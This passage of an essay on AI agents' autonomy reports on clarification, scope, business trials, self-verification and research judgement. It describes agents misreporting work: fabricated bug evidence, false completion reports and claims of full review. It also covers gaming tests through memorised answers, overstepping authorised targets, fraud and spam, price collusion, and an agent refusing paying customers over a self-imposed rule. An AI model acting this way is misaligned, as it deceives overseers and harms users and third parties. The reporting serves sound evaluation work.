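These success rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary requests require a clarifying question, because the researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without the missing information. The simulated colleague, a smaller model, was also unusually unhelpful. It replied "irrelevant question" unless the agent asked about one of the planted gaps, whereas a real colleague would often answer a vague question with something useful.

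Newer models did much better under more favourable conditions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request, could question a simulated client without limit, and then built the software alone. It passed a job only if the software passed every acceptance test. GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the jobs, Claude Opus 5 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%.

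With two weaker models, Li and colleagues also varied how much information was available.

| Model | No questions | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-5.6 Luna failed 51 jobs when it had to ask the client for requirements and 25 when it received them all in writing. This suggests that roughly half of its failures after asking came from information it had not obtained or had misunderstood, and the rest from the programming itself. Misunderstanding seems to have been a smaller problem than missing information, since models later misdescribed a requirement only 3% to 6% of the time when the client had fully disclosed it.

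The 6% figure probably exaggerates the harm of guessing. The missing details included how the tests would start the program and what form its output should take. An agent can't guess these, and a client might not care about them. But the instructions told agents to clarify important details, so the study hardly tested whether they would have thought to ask on their own.

The simulated client was also better informed than most real clients. Li and colleagues took its requirements from recorded conversations between real clients and their freelancers, so it knew from the start some things that the real client may have worked out along the way. In conversations where requirements emerged after the initial request, an average of 31% of them appeared after the first quarter of the exchange. SWE-Clar's agents could not ask questions once they had started building.

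Recent products let agents ask questions while they work. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, describes behaviour close to the formula above, in which the model fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model can send a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply, so asking delays the work less. If nobody responds, it makes an assumption where that seems sensible but waits on consequential decisions. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the model correctly judges which decisions are consequential.

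### Staying within the authorised scope

An agent also faces conflicting aims when it can't finish a task within the limits it was given. It can report that it is stuck, or it can finish the task by exceeding its permissions.

OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible cybersecurity tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they were authorised to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

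A drop from 48% to zero between successive models is strong evidence that training can change how an agent resolves this conflict, but it doesn't mean that Astra never oversteps. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, Astra still received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that models may notice when they are being tested, which limits what such results show about behaviour elsewhere. The test that showed the drop to zero also had a defined target, whereas a company's limits are often unwritten, such as an understanding that nobody changes the payment system in December.

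### Agents that run businesses

Long business trials come closer to testing how an agent sets priorities, because it receives a broad aim and decides what to do each day. An agent in charge of an engineering project would face similar choices about what to do first and what to give up, though the trials aren't engineering projects themselves.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran small shops in the company's offices. The first version, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the second phase, when Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, added tools for tracking customers and stock, and appointed another agent as chief executive.

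The agents still struggled to choose between making a profit and pleasing customers. The agent acting as chief executive cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the entire price. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic suspects that many such problems came from training the models to be helpful. Nobody had told the agents how much profit to give up for a customer's goodwill, so they may have fallen back on a preference from training.

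The agents also lacked background knowledge that nobody had thought to put in their instructions. They were ready to agree a price for onions months in advance until an employee mentioned a 1958 US law against such contracts. One of them, Claudius, offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. One of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. People still had to deliver goods, stock shelves and help the agents out of awkward situations with customers.

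Results are better in simulation. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the AI testing company that helped run Project Vend, gives an agent $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate, and cope with late deliveries and refund demands. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and were good at finding cheap stock.

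This is good evidence that agents can pursue one aim through thousands of messages, but it is little evidence of how they handle unstated priorities. Under the agent's instructions, only its final bank balance counts, whereas a real owner would also care about the law and the shop's reputation. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that agents began to coordinate prices in a version where they compete and can email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Price-fixing between competitors is illegal in the United States, and a human manager would be expected to know that without being told.

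Agents did worse when they also had to choose the business. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents come up with their own business ideas and try to make a profit in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models.

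| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra ranked first because it did little. It spent an average of only $65 per business on advertising, would not agree to websites' terms of service on their behalf, and asked people for help 21 times. It also applied a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it refused customers who were ready to pay. Fable advertised heavily and sold same-day funeral programmes and energy reports for builders. Neon was the most independent, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms.

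An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three. That is partly a flaw in the scoring, since few new businesses make a profit in their first three days, but it also shows the problem with unstated priorities. Astra's caution was right if the owner wanted to lose as little as possible that week, but Fable's spending might have been wiser if the owner wanted regular customers by spring. An instruction to make a profit is consistent with either goal, and an employee would probably know which one the owner meant or ask.

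A vaguer goal had worse results in another company's trial. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven agents $300 and a computer each, and telling them to "make as much money as possible" in 72 hours. They earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Almost all the agents were idle most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. The false invoices and spam pursued the stated goal but ignored limits that the instruction left unstated. The idleness is harder to explain this way, because an agent that took the instruction literally would have kept working.

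### What an employee knows

Suppose the engineer gives the job of cutting training costs to a colleague who has been at the company for two years. The colleague may know that someone tried the cheap machines last year and lost a week of results, that the most expensive experiments are the ones the chief executive talks about, and that one manager uses "urgent" to mean today while another uses it to mean this month. People learn such things in meetings, from colleagues' reactions, and from which projects get praised or cancelled. Documents usually record what a company decided, but often leave out why, which options it rejected, and how strongly people felt.

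The company could record more of this and give the agent a better memory, and much of the evidence supports doing so. Written requirements raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success on freelance jobs from 6% to 75%, and Project Vend's checking procedure worked as a kind of institutional memory. Agents' memory is also improving. In Codex, Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up and search earlier windows for requirements missing from the notes.

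But an agent may not use the information it has. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that manages a shop in San Francisco and dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent had forgotten a policy it wrote, and someone had to remind it of the rules before it dismissed the worker. This is a single case, but more storage alone would not have prevented the lapse. An agent has to suspect that its records contain something relevant before it searches them, which is much like noticing a gap in a request.

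More records can also mean more contradictions. An agent that reads every message in the company might find a plan from March that puts cost first and a remark from June that puts speed first. The remark doesn't automatically override the plan, because it may have come from a junior employee or applied to only one project. People often use what they know about who has authority over what to settle such conflicts, and a company could write some of that down too.

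Records are least useful for priorities that nobody has set. If the managers have never had to choose between saving $50,000 and finishing an experiment a month earlier, their preference won't be on record. A good employee would take the choice to someone with the authority to make it, and an agent could do the same if it recognised the choice. Better records would therefore reduce the number of questions an agent needs to ask, but not eliminate them.

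Trinh and colleagues go further and say that people will always have knowledge in their heads that no model can infer from its surroundings. Their experiment can't establish this, because they put the missing answers where the agent could not find them. A more direct test would be to give the same agent a series of open mandates at one company, with and without access to the company's messages and meeting notes, and have managers judge its choices without knowing whether it had that access.

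## Can agents tell whether their own work is right?

Even an agent that knows exactly what a company wants has to check whether its work meets that goal. An engineer can check the work on a short ticket, but during a week of unsupervised work the agent has to catch its own mistakes, or it will build later work on them.

### When checking is easier than producing

A good general method for sorting a million numbers needs about 20 million comparisons. Checking that the result is in order takes fewer than a million, because a program only has to compare each number with the next. Mathematical proofs are a more extreme case. A proof can take years to find, but a proof checker can quickly confirm that each step follows from the ones before.

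These checks are easy to run partly because they are narrow. A sorting program that threw away all its input would pass the first check, which tests only whether the output is in order, because an empty list counts as ordered. A second check has to confirm that the output contains the same numbers as the input. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that it is the theorem somebody wanted.

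Other work can be harder to check than to produce. An agent might design a database in an afternoon, but it could take years to find out whether the design is easy to maintain, because that depends on which changes people will want and who will have to make them. A reviewer can look for warning signs, such as the same rule written out in five places, but can only use them to predict how hard maintenance will be.

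Engineers usually combine several kinds of check. The table shows how five of them apply to the narrow ticket from the first section, in which an agent speeds up a training job by loading the next batch of data in advance.

| Check | Typical wait | A fault it can catch | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Seconds | A misspelt function name | Batches load in the wrong order |
| Tests | Minutes | Batches load in the wrong order | The job is no faster |
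| Measured performance | Hours | The job is no faster | The code duplicates a loader the team already has |
| Expert review | Hours or days | The code duplicates a loader the team already has | Memory use creeps up and crashes the job after three weeks |
| Use over time | Weeks or years | The crash after three weeks | Damage that nobody notices or traces to this change |

The order is approximate, since a test can catch a bug that a reviewer overlooks. But the checks lower in the table generally take longer and are harder to automate, so they are less suitable for scoring huge numbers of attempts in reinforcement learning. METR suspected that agents would therefore do better on work that a program can score than on work that needs a human judge.

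### Patches that pass the tests and still get rejected

In August 2025, METR published a small test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Each issue had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The model's code passed the developers' tests, which it had not seen, 38% of the time. METR then read 15 of the submissions, four of which had passed, and found none that was ready to merge into the project's main code.

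All four submissions lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't correctly do what the issue asked. In one task, the agent wrote a working function for cutting up text that contains emoji, but it ignored a library function that already did part of the job, added unnecessary checks and left out key documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the average time the original work took.

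Four submissions is a small sample, and METR's reviewers did not work on the projects. A later study, METR (2026), fixed both problems. METR hired four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

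METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when automatic tests did, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

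Maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't fix the issue, broke other code, or were badly written by the project's standards. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 had about the same acceptance rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected patches failed only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

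METR rightly does not treat the result as a fundamental limit. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. All five models are more than a year old. METR found only weak evidence that the gap was widening over time, and that evidence disappeared when it looked only at models that had been the best available on release. In Epoch AI's November 2026 test, no model met the employee standard on any task, which suggests that human graders still find many problems with models' work, though the test covered a different kind of work.

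Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. In METR's sample, this happened on only one of 27 issues, where maintainers approved a patch that the tests had rejected. Even so, tests that reject correct solutions were one of OpenAI's two reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified. The other was contamination, meaning that models may have seen the benchmark's problems or solutions during training. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes contamination as a growing problem.

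### A fabricated bug reproduction

When a maintainer rejects a patch, the agent gets feedback from outside its own work. An agent that checks itself has only the evidence it gathers, and it can gather the wrong evidence or make some up. Programmer Dan Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes a 2025 case in which an agent did both.

Luu asked OpenAI's Codex which change between two dates had introduced a user interface bug. Codex first named a change made after the second date, which was impossible, and then one or two others that were obviously wrong. Its next answer was plausible. When Luu asked for proof, Codex reported that it had written a test and confirmed the answer.

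Luu then asked for a video of the bug in the full program. Codex falsely replied that it lacked permission, but offered a video from a simpler automated browser. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu was still suspicious, ran the real program by hand, and found that the evidence was fake. Codex had built an artificial environment in which the feature would appear to break after the change.

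Searching weeks of changes for the cause of a bug is slow, but checking one suspect takes only two runs of the program, one before the change and one after. This was exactly the kind of problem where checking is easy. The agent's checks failed because the agent controlled everything they depended on, including the test, the environment and the report. Luu's check worked because it used the real program. (Luu still considered the experience good enough to start using agents much more.)

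One anecdote about a model from 2025 can't show how often this happens. But it combines three problems that researchers have since studied separately.

### Tests that share the code's mistake

Suppose a shop offers a discount on orders of "over 100 units", and an agent takes this to include orders of exactly 100. It writes code that gives the discount at 100 units and a test that expects it. The test passes. It can catch a typing mistake in the code but not the misreading, because the agent based both the code and the test on that misreading.

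*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, by Yang, He and colleagues (2026), describes several real cases in which tests passed even though the code was faulty. In one, a plugin started in 19 milliseconds in a test that used a mock client, a stand-in for the real service. The agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. In another, an agent had to make sure that every version of a database table had the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests passed, but the code skipped the indexes on tables that already had a certain kind of key. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents write tests based on the same misunderstandings as their code.

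Tests written by agents may also simply be too shallow to find real bugs. Luu quotes a compiler engineer who finds them just "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review", with little deliberate effort to break the code.

One remedy is to separate doing the work from checking it. After an AI security audit of their software, Willison (2026) and a colleague split most of the issues so that one wrote a test that exposed the problem and the other wrote the fix, each with agents running different models. Two people then have to understand each issue instead of one, which is extra work that self-checking was supposed to avoid.

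### Good scores for the wrong reason

An agent that can run the tests without limit can also shape its work to pass them. *SpecBench*, by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), tries to measure how far test scores then diverge from how well the software does what it was meant to do. Agents build 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. They can see tests that cover each feature separately. Hidden tests combine features that the written specification already requires. In a database, for example, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden one might join them, group the results and filter the groups.

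Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but many did far worse on the hidden ones. With Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points. The gap tended to grow with program size. The worst gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines, where an agent passed all the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. More rounds of improvement did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases became worse.

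In the most blatant example, the "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised answers to the visible tests. But Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling the whole gap reward hacking, because an agent that honestly tried to make the features work together and failed would have the same gap. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the problem were lack of skill.

The number of tests also complicates the result on program size. The short tasks averaged 53 visible tests for about 5,100 lines of code, and the long ones 54 for about 45,600. The long tasks therefore had almost nine times as much code per visible test, so it is unsurprising that the gap grew. SpecBench is good evidence that a large program can pass its tests while much of it doesn't work, but weaker evidence about how often agents cheat.

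METR looks for cheating by reading what agents did. METR found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When it discarded the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability.

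Agents can also hide failures when they aren't trying to pass a test. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke describes asking for a program that groups wiki pages by topic with a particular clustering method. Agents tend to add a simpler backup, such as grouping the pages alphabetically, that runs if the main method fails. The program then produces groups even when the clustering fails, so its owner may not know whether the clustering has ever worked.

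### False reports of completion

A person who delegates a week of work will often read only the agent's report. Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence in 162 reports (37%), and three or more such claims in 57.

This doesn't mean that 37% of the tasks failed, because a false claim can be minor. In one case from the wider collection, the agent miscounted, reporting 14 items on a to-do list that had 10. But in a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated how much of the task had succeeded.

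Many of these reports mixed false claims with real work. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done". Another said that a new version was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy version was the old one. A reader who saw the passing tests or the status check would have found the report convincing.

Once someone had challenged a false claim, resolving it typically took three more messages from the user and under six minutes of recorded agent time. These figures leave out the time people spent noticing the problem, reading and thinking. They also leave out false claims that nobody challenged, which are likely to do more damage.

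*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models under more controlled conditions. Agents had to review a set of files, for example to audit a billing service or decide whether a payments service was ready for release. All the files fitted in the models' context windows. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared nowhere else.

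Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 27% it didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 was misleading in 59% of its incomplete reviews and GPT-5.6 Luna in 96%. More capable models were not clearly more honest about gaps. Agents required to use sub-agents opened more files, but most of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

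The scenarios also contained planted defects. Agents that had opened every file missed 32% of them, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%, and agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%. Honest reports therefore did not indicate more thorough reviews, but they are useful because readers learn from them that someone still has to check the work.

Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The 37% figure from real reports is a better guide to ordinary work, although it covers many kinds of false claim.

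Training may be part of the cause. If a grader can't distinguish finished work from a convincing account of it, training can teach a model to write more convincing accounts. OpenAI blamed such graders for false claims by its earlier model o3, then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94% of the reviews they left incomplete.

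Jason Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, calls this "silent failing" and argues that it explains most claims of agents working alone for days, because later work builds on the hidden failure and the owner believes the project succeeded. This is plausible for projects that nobody checked. But Gorman also doubts that this kind of technology will ever be reliable on long tasks, which doesn't follow. GPT-6 Astra passed every acceptance test on most of the freelance jobs in SWE-Clar, and its success on those jobs was not judged by its own report.

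### Models prefer their own work

A company could ask a model to judge its own output separately, without seeing the steps that produced it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested how well this works on code in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve models judged whether programs, including their own, would pass each of 5,685 tests. The researchers knew the right answers because they could run the tests.

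Researchers counted how often a model acting as judge wrongly marked a program's failed tests as passed. GPT-5 did this about 20 times as often with its own code as with code by unrelated models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio was 1.8, and some models showed no clear preference for their own code. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its high ratio need not mean many errors. But its errors were concentrated in its own failing code, where a self-checking agent most needs accurate verdicts.

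The preference may come from repeated error rather than favouritism. A model that wrote faulty code because it misread the problem will probably misread it again when judging the code. Pombal and colleagues report that the preference persists when they control for difficulty, but that control may not account for a blind spot peculiar to one model. With either cause, an agent checking its own work is more likely to accept faulty code.

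A model may also prefer its own output because that output is better, an objection that *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises against many earlier studies. The objection doesn't apply to the code experiment, which counted only mistaken approvals, or to Epoch AI's finding that models preferred their own research to human work that Epoch considered better.

On an instruction-following test, a majority vote among models from five developers reduced the preference without eliminating it. Judges from different developers are less likely to miss the same errors, though they may still have learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

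### What an honest warning is worth

Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, and an agent does it correctly 90% of the time at negligible cost. Reviewing the result takes four hours and reveals every mistake, and the person redoes failed work from scratch. The table compares several ways of handling 100 such tasks, 10 of which the agent gets wrong.

| Arrangement | Reviewing | Doing or redoing | Total | Saving |
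|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person does everything | 0 h | 800 h | 800 h | none |
| Person reviews every result | 400 h | 80 h | 480 h | 40% |
| Agent flags exactly the 10 failures | 0 h | 80 h | 80 h | 90% |
| Agent flags the 10 failures and 9 correct results | 76 h | 80 h | 156 h | about 80% |

If a person reviews everything, the saving is the agent's success rate minus review time as a share of the time the work takes, here 90% − 50% = 40%. An agent that succeeded only half the time would save nothing. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99% would eliminate nine tenths of the failures but raise the saving only to 49%, because the person would still spend 400 hours reviewing. If the agent honestly flags its failures, the saving rises to 90% without the agent getting any better at the work.

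Repairing a failed result may take less time than starting again. If a repair takes a third as long as doing the work, as METR estimated for patches that passed their tests, the time saved with full review rises from 40% to 47%. Review still takes by far the most time.

The third and fourth rows assume that the agent flags every failure. If it might miss some, the person has to decide whether to review the unflagged results too. As with asking questions, review is worthwhile when it takes less time than it is expected to save, which is the chance of a hidden mistake multiplied by the extra time lost if the mistake is found later.

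If an agent gets 10 of 100 results wrong and flags none of them, a four-hour review of a result saves time on average only if finding a mistake late would waste more than 40 hours (4/0.1). If the agent flags eight of the ten failures, the other two are among 92 unflagged results, and the threshold for reviewing those rises to 184 hours, so a manager could skip many more reviews. If it flags only two of the ten, the threshold is 49 hours, and the flags make little difference.

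The agents in Smyth and colleagues' scenarios disclosed only about 20% of their incomplete reviews, which is close to the last case. The comparison is rough, because an incomplete review isn't the same as a failed task and agents may have less to hide in ordinary tasks. But it suggests that the most valuable improvement for many companies would be an agent that identifies and reports its doubtful results.

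### Review as the bottleneck

At four hours per review, one person can check at most two eight-hour tasks a day, no matter how many agents are running. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. If they produced only an hour's worth of human work in each hour, and reviewing that work took half as long as doing it, each researcher would need almost 23 hours a day to review it all. Agents probably spend much of their running time monitoring and waiting for experiments, which needs little review, but researchers still can't be checking most of the output closely.

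More direct evidence is mostly anecdotal. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, an engineer told Newport that features written with Claude Code had twice crashed the company's product. The engineer said that code someone else wrote is hard to understand, so it is easy to skip the review when everyone is trying to work ten times faster. As an example of where this can lead, Willison (2026) quotes a developer who describes a team on its fourth attempt to fix a bug. The person responsible for the feature has to ask Claude where its data comes from, and neither that person nor the colleague watching can tell whether the answer is true.

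Luu doubts that human review is the right safeguard. Luu used to work at Centaur, a processor company that did not routinely review code. Instead, about 1,000 machines constantly ran tests, most of them newly generated at random, and customers encountered fewer than one significant bug a year. Random tests can find cases that the code's author never considered, although somebody still has to specify what counts as a failure.

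This is a good argument that review isn't essential, but the company needed about as many test engineers as designers. Luu says the method has worked on every kind of software that sceptics have suggested as an exception. Agents that write the random tests often find serious bugs within minutes, but they miss basic cases unless a person directs them.

### Can AI reviewers take over?

One response to a shortage of reviewers is to have agents do the reviewing, and some of the evidence is encouraging. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares an agent's report with the record of its work. The detector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Astra found only 60% when it was just asked to look for unfaithful claims, so much of the benefit came from telling it what kinds of error to check for.

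If a reviewer could find failed work as well as this detector finds false claims, a person would have to look at about 11 of the 100 results in the example above, and one or two failures would be missed. Nobody has shown that a reviewer can do this. The detector checks whether a report matches the record, and an accurate report can describe a bad design. Yang and colleagues also labelled the test data themselves, using rules much like the ones they gave the detector, so its score would probably be lower on other data.

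OverclaimBench, a set of review scenarios from Smyth and colleagues, in effect tests AI reviewers. Agents reported a planted defect 83% of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, and 2% of the time when they had not. The models were therefore fairly good at recognising problems but bad at reading everything they were supposed to. The incomplete reading looks fixable, because ordinary software can list the files an agent never opened and send the agent back to them.

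False alarms are another problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models systematically overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements. One developer told Luu about spending a day sorting real vulnerabilities from a lot of worthless claims in security reports that Anthropic had forwarded from its Mythos model. Luu has had better results from asking several independent agents to confirm each bug, especially when some are told to be contrarian. This takes more computing but saves people time.

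AI reviewers would be riskier as graders in training, because the models they grade could learn to persuade them. Yang and colleagues cite a model that had to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making its predictions more accurate.

Luu has also tried to build a loop in which agents improve software quality by themselves, but has not found one that works without feedback from a person or from the software in use. Some companies now rely heavily on feedback from software in use. Willison describes Spawn, a service for making games with AI, whose agents release changes every hour and read every error and bug report. About 60% of the agents' work starts from a production error, a bug report, something odd in the logs or a feature request. Finding mistakes after release can work when they only disrupt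 a game for an hour, but it is a poor way to catch serious ones, such as a payment system charging customers twice.

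## Can agents judge which ideas are worth pursuing?

A reviewer can reject finished work, but by then the resources have already been spent. An agent that runs its own projects also needs taste, which here means the ability to predict which ideas will prove worthwhile before doing the work and to tell when to abandon one. These judgements can be right or wrong. If two engineers rank the same ten ideas and their company carries out all ten, the results show who ranked them better. Companies rarely do this because they rank ideas to avoid carrying out most of them.

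### Why taste matters more as execution gets cheaper

Suppose an engineer has a long list of ideas for cutting the cost of training jobs, and one in ten would work. Each idea takes nine days to program and one day to test on processors that the whole team shares. If the engineer picks at random, they will need ten attempts on average, or 100 days, to find one that works. A colleague with better taste, whose picks work one time in five, will need 50 days. The table shows what happens as agents make the programming faster.

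| Programming time per idea | One pick in ten works | One pick in five works |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 100 days | 50 days |
| 0.9 days | 19 days | 9.5 days |
| 0.09 days | 10.9 days | 5.5 days |
| 0.009 days | 10.1 days | 5.0 days |

The first tenfold speedup in programming saves 81% of the time. The second saves 43% of the time that remains, and the third only 7%, because each idea still needs a day of testing. Better taste halves the time in every row, so it saves less than the first speedup but becomes the main way left to save time as programming gets faster.

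Judgement matters less if ideas also become quick to test. An agent that could test an idea in a minute could try a thousand in less than a day, and would hardly need to choose between them. Some of AI's best results in optimisation come from problems where testing is quick. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that made a kernel used in the protein-folding program AlphaFold more than 15% faster than the best human version. The expert engineers who had set the problem found its strategy similar to those of the best humans, "but executed better".

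The same essay contrasts this with Muon, a training method that people invented in October 2024 while competing to train a small language model as fast as possible. Muon cut the record time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. It came from original research, so somebody had to think an unfamiliar approach was worth the effort. But agents in 2024 were far weaker than today's, so the example can't show that a current agent would have missed the idea.

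### Designing tests that METR would use

In one judgement task in METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment and colleagues), models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Writing code for an evaluation is routine work for an agent, but it is harder to foresee whether the evaluation will measure something METR needs to know and whether models will find a way to cheat.

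Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at this kind of task, and models from a year ago as "clearly below the bar".

The two findings are compatible if the bar is lower than the standard for adoption. That seems the most likely explanation, although Newsroom America does not define the bar. A job applicant's sample project can be good enough to earn an offer even if the company would never use it. Similarly, an evaluation can be sound but duplicate one that METR already has, or answer a question that nobody there is asking.

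The number of designs scored also matters. If METR had scored 20, a model whose designs were useful 14% of the time would have had about a one in twenty chance of producing no useful ones. Newsroom America also doesn't mention any human designs scored the same way. Some of the staff's first drafts would presumably fail, just as open-source maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted.

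The change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is therefore good evidence of progress, but it doesn't provide a rate to extrapolate. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Scoring philosophical arguments

In METR's other judgement task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task is probably based on *Language Model Conceptual Argumentation* (LMCA), a dataset that METR (2026) had used to test Opus 5.5 in September. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments (2026)* introduced LMCA.

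Anthropic describes a dataset of 560 texts that each take a position, with 1,461 arguments against them. A researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, and other people independently rated some of them. Most philosophical questions have no answer key, so the dataset relies instead on the fact that people who disagree about the answer can often agree that a particular objection misses the point.

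Raters follow a detailed rubric that covers, for example, whether an argument is correct and how central it is to the position it attacks. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average rating, multiplied by 100. Epoch AI gives an estimated ceiling of about 85, because even careful experts don't fully agree. The experts' ratings are considerably closer to one another than the models' ratings are to theirs.

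A correlation measures whether a model puts arguments in roughly the right order. Adding two points to every rating would not change the correlation, so it does not penalise a model for rating everything too highly. An agent in charge of a project needs to pick the best of ten ideas and also notice when all ten are bad, but a model with a high correlation may only be able to do the first.

The task is also very different from engineering. It tests whether a model can recognise a weak reason, and no later experiment will show that the model was right and the experts wrong. Most of the labels reflect one researcher's judgement, so a model with different but defensible views would lose points.

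### METR's tests of whole research projects

METR has also watched models work on research problems. On one unpublished machine-learning problem, Claude Mythos Preview found four of the five key insights and Opus 4.6 found two. METR's researchers saw Mythos Preview test hypotheses, debug failures and reason competently about complex problems, according to *METR*, a reference page on the organisation's part in assessing the model.

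The model missed the fifth insight partly because it judged its ideas poorly and did too little to test them. METR also gave it very little time, so the result is a lower bound on what the model could do. It is hard to tell how much of the failure came from poor judgement and how much from the time limit.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised information poorly. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

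METR (2026) came to a similar view of Mythos 5.2, based on tests and information from September. It judged the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at verifiable tasks. Its main evidence was a strong result in a restricted version of the small-model training competition that produced Muon. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text before METR approved it.

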